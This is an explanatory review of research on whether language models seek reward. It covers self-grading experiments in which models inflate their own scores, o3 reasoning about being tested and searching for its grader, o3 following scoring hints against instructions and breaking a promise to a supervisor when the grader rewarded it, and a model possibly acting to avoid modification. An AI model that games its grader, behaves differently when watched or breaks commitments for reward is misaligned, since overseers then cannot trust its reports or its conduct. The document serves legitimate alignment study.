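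*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* begins with a formal condition for preferring control of the reward channel. The agent's reward depends only on what it observes, and lies between 0 and 1. A task action can affect the observation only by changing the world, while a wireheading action can affect it directly. Suppose that

1. the wireheading action always brings an expected reward of 1,
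2. no task action ever brings more than some limit r_task, which is below 1, and
3. the wireheading action is always available.

An agent that wireheads at every step then collects the largest possible total, which is again 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. If it does one step of honest work first and wireheads afterwards, it gets at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1 − r_task

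which is above zero whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, wireheading at once is worth 10 and working for one step first is worth at most 9.8. The result describes the best policy for reward. It doesn't say whether training will find that policy, and it fails if honest work can also earn a perfect score.

David Africa and Hans Ting then trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text, and trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples.

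The experiment had three conditions. In Control, the model answered and its reward was the true score. In Honest, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In Selfgrade, its reward was the grade it gave itself. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward.

| Measure | Control | Honest | Selfgrade |
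|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on summaries, reward | about 0.20 | not given | about 0.95 |
| Llama on summaries, accuracy | about 0.20 | not given | about 0.05 |
| Grade minus accuracy, summaries | no grade | about 0.55 | about 0.92 |
| Grade minus accuracy, film reviews | no grade | near zero or below | about 0.20 |

On summaries, control of the reward added about 0.37 to an inflation of 0.55 that was already present without it. Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure, since a decent summary can share few words with the reference.

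These results support the habit reading. In Selfgrade, each high grade leads to an update that makes high grades more likely, and this would happen even if the network had no representation of reward. Correct answers receive no extra reward, so the fall in accuracy isn't surprising either. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest this may mean that capable models treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add single digits and the training did little to erase that ability.

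### Reasoning about the grader

Larger models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and some of it is about how they will be scored. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis, written with Apollo Research, of part of its o3 model's training, before any safety training. The analysis uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is dealing with.

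Metagaming increased during this training, on tests of both alignment and ability. On the alignment tests, the model wrote that it might be in such a test in 20.6 per cent of samples, up from 2 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its surroundings for a presumed grader more often. But successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments.

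A model that considers several guesses about what will count is doing more than following a habit, so this is weak evidence that its goal is a high score. As Turner notes, a model that mentions reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, imitating texts about AI, or pursuing some other goal that a high score would serve. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a hostile reply to the analysis, questions whether the published transcripts contain metagaming at all.

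Later training reduced metagaming unevenly. On a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI has not established whether the large fall in metagaming means the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing the reasoning down.

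*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a more direct test on the same training run. The model gets an instruction about what kind of number to output and a hint that the scoring favours the opposite. A late version of the model followed the hint more often than an early version or the finished o3. It even decoded a hint written in a programming language known to be very hard to reason in, and it sometimes followed the hint after a clear statement that doing so would be misaligned. A fixed habit could hardly produce this behaviour, so the result favours the view that the model's goal was a high score. However, the model often persuaded itself that its developers wanted it to follow the hint, which would mean it misunderstood the task.

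### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best test of reward-seeking so far is close to the last column of the factory table, in which the agent learns that something else will determine its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader and recorded whether their behaviour changed to match. They trained each model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that presented a new grading rule as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on it. Stating the rule in the prompt would have been unreliable, because models often recognise such statements as a test.

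A model told only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The documents therefore set the grader against someone else, such as the developer. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and the developer wants the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers in style f, then

gap = R(grader wants f) − R(developer wants f)

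A model that always does what it thinks the grader wants has a gap of 1, and one that always sides with the developer has a gap of −1. A model with a fixed habit or a fixed idea of the task has a gap of 0.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly indicated whom each copy had learned to please. On three harder sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weak training.

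They then tested four saved versions of o3 from the training run that OpenAI had analysed. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

In a second experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

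| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, although it then also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second honesty test gave a similar pattern.

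This is the strongest evidence for a score goal, but following the grader's supposed wishes is different from tampering with the grader. The factory agent that puts a weight on the scales cares about its score, and so might an agent that starts making pins when it hears that pins now count. The experiment resembles the pin case, so it doesn't show whether the late version of o3 would choose Overwrite and doesn't meet Turner's test.

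Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents concerned coding style and never mentioned the cheats, so the models had learned something about the grader that was broader than a habit of cheating.

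Other effects of such training are harder to classify. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to misalignment well beyond the original tasks. Such misalignment is also more than a habit, but misbehaviour where no score is at stake isn't evidence that the model is aiming for a high score. OpenAI ran some of the same tests during o3's training and found no such misbehaviour.

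The evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also doesn't show *why* a model follows the grader. The model may pursue approval for its own sake, or because a low score could lead someone to modify it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds related motives, in which the model pursues something other than reward on the current task, such as being the version that its developers deploy. Models with these different motives may behave the same way during training and differ only once the grader is gone.

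Motives are even harder to establish outside such controlled tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Wanting this is more than a habit, but an agent would want it whether it cared about the score itself or mistakenly thought that passing the test was its task.
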